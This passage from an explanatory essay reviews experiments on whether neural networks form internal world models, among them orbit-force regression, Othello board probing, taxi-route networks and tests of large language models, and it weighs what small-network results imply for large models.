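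They then trained it further on a few examples to output the force on a planet, and used a program to search for a formula that fitted its predictions. Newton's law makes the force proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them. For five samples of solar systems, the search returned five different formulas, all wrong. One was cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't include the distance. When they ran the same test on a simple method that was given the true masses, positions and velocities, the search found Newton's law every time.

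One objection is that a perfect predictor of orbits need not represent a planet's mass, which affects the force but has practically no effect on the planet's orbit around a much heavier sun. To address this, Vafa and colleagues gave the network two force values from each test orbit, after which only the distance still varied. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with comparable masses, and its answers implied a force that shrinks exponentially with distance, which is also wrong.

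A network can fail to find Newton's law and still have a model of the orbits, such as Kepler's ellipses. But this network also did badly at learning other simple functions of the planets' positions, velocities and masses, so its predictions don't seem to be organised around any of these. The test measures what a network can easily learn next, which can differ from what its activity already contains.

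Their results for Othello make that difference clearer. When they trained an Othello network further to output the board, the board was often wrong but still allowed exactly the right set of legal moves. The network had kept enough of the board to predict moves. The original training still helped with new tasks. For example, a transformer already trained to predict moves reached 96% accuracy at identifying which colour had more discs, compared with 75% for one trained from scratch.

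### Large language models

Researchers have less control over experiments on large language models. *From Tokens to States* (2026) says that these models develop world models, and cites evidence that Llama-2's internal activity encodes places and dates linearly. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* urges caution about this evidence because simple counts of which words occur near each other already contain a rough map of the world. For example, texts that mention Lyon also tend to mention Paris. The map inside the network may therefore fail the "learned" condition.

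*Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026) applies the 2025 definition more directly. A language model must infer the layout of a small artificial world from its prompt and then perform a different task in that world. The experimenters use linear probes to look for the layout and interventions to test whether the model's answers depend on it. As the title indicates, worked examples in the prompt lead models to use these representations, which suggests that whether a model uses a representation can depend on the prompt. The interventions make this stronger evidence than probing alone, though it concerns worlds that a prompt can describe completely.

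*Why We Need World Models for AGI* (2026) compared language models with an agent that had an explicit world model, giving both the same written description of a planning task. The language models made invalid moves and lost track of the state more often than the agent did. This could be because they don't keep an updated representation of the situation, but they could also have kept one and planned badly with it. The paper warns against treating the result as a general claim about language models.

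Earlier tests had similar results and similar limits. In 2024, GPT-4 solved every puzzle in a set about seating three people, but its compression score was only 0.21. When two sets of clues left the same arrangements possible, it often accepted different further statements after each. In 2025, Vafa and colleagues gave o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro the positions of a planet and ten values of the force on it, without saying what the values measured. Most of the models' estimates of the missing values were poor, although their training text must have included Newton's law many times. This test used only five solar systems, and newer models have since replaced all of the models mentioned here.

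### What small networks can show

The Othello network has about 25 million adjustable numbers and was trained on a single game. A large language model is thousands of times bigger and is trained on text that includes recipes, court cases and computer code. We can't learn from small experiments how often it uses a world model, or on which subjects.

These experiments can refute claims about what must happen. The Othello network learned an internal board from next-token prediction alone and uses it, so such training can teach more than surface statistics. The taxi networks make near-perfect predictions without having a coherent map, which means that such predictions are not enough to infer one. Both results apply to large models, because the claims they refute were supposed to hold for every network.

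Applying the details of these experiments to language models is riskier. Human writing resembles tournament play because people write with a purpose and leave most possible sentences unwritten. But there is far more of it, and the same facts appear in many different contexts, which may help a network form a more coherent model. The taxi results suggest that more data isn't enough by itself. The network trained on routes with altered street lengths had over ten times as many routes as the one trained only on the shortest routes, but its compression score was no better.

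### Imperfect models

A defender of the popular reading can reply that an imperfect model is still a model. People find their way around cities using mental maps with missing streets and wrong angles. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* requires its equations to hold only approximately, and it allows a model to be local, working for some inputs but not others. It suggests that local models may be the most we can hope to find in general-purpose systems.

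The reply works against anyone who treats one wrong turn as proof that a network has no model. The taxi networks probably do represent parts of Manhattan. But the more errors we allow a "model" to have, the less we learn from being told that a network has one. Someone who relies on a taxi network wants to know whether it can route around a closed street, and the network trained on shortest routes usually couldn't.

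The word "always" is still wrong under a lower standard. The program that rates all seven columns equally is right more than 99% of the time without even a poor internal representation of the board.
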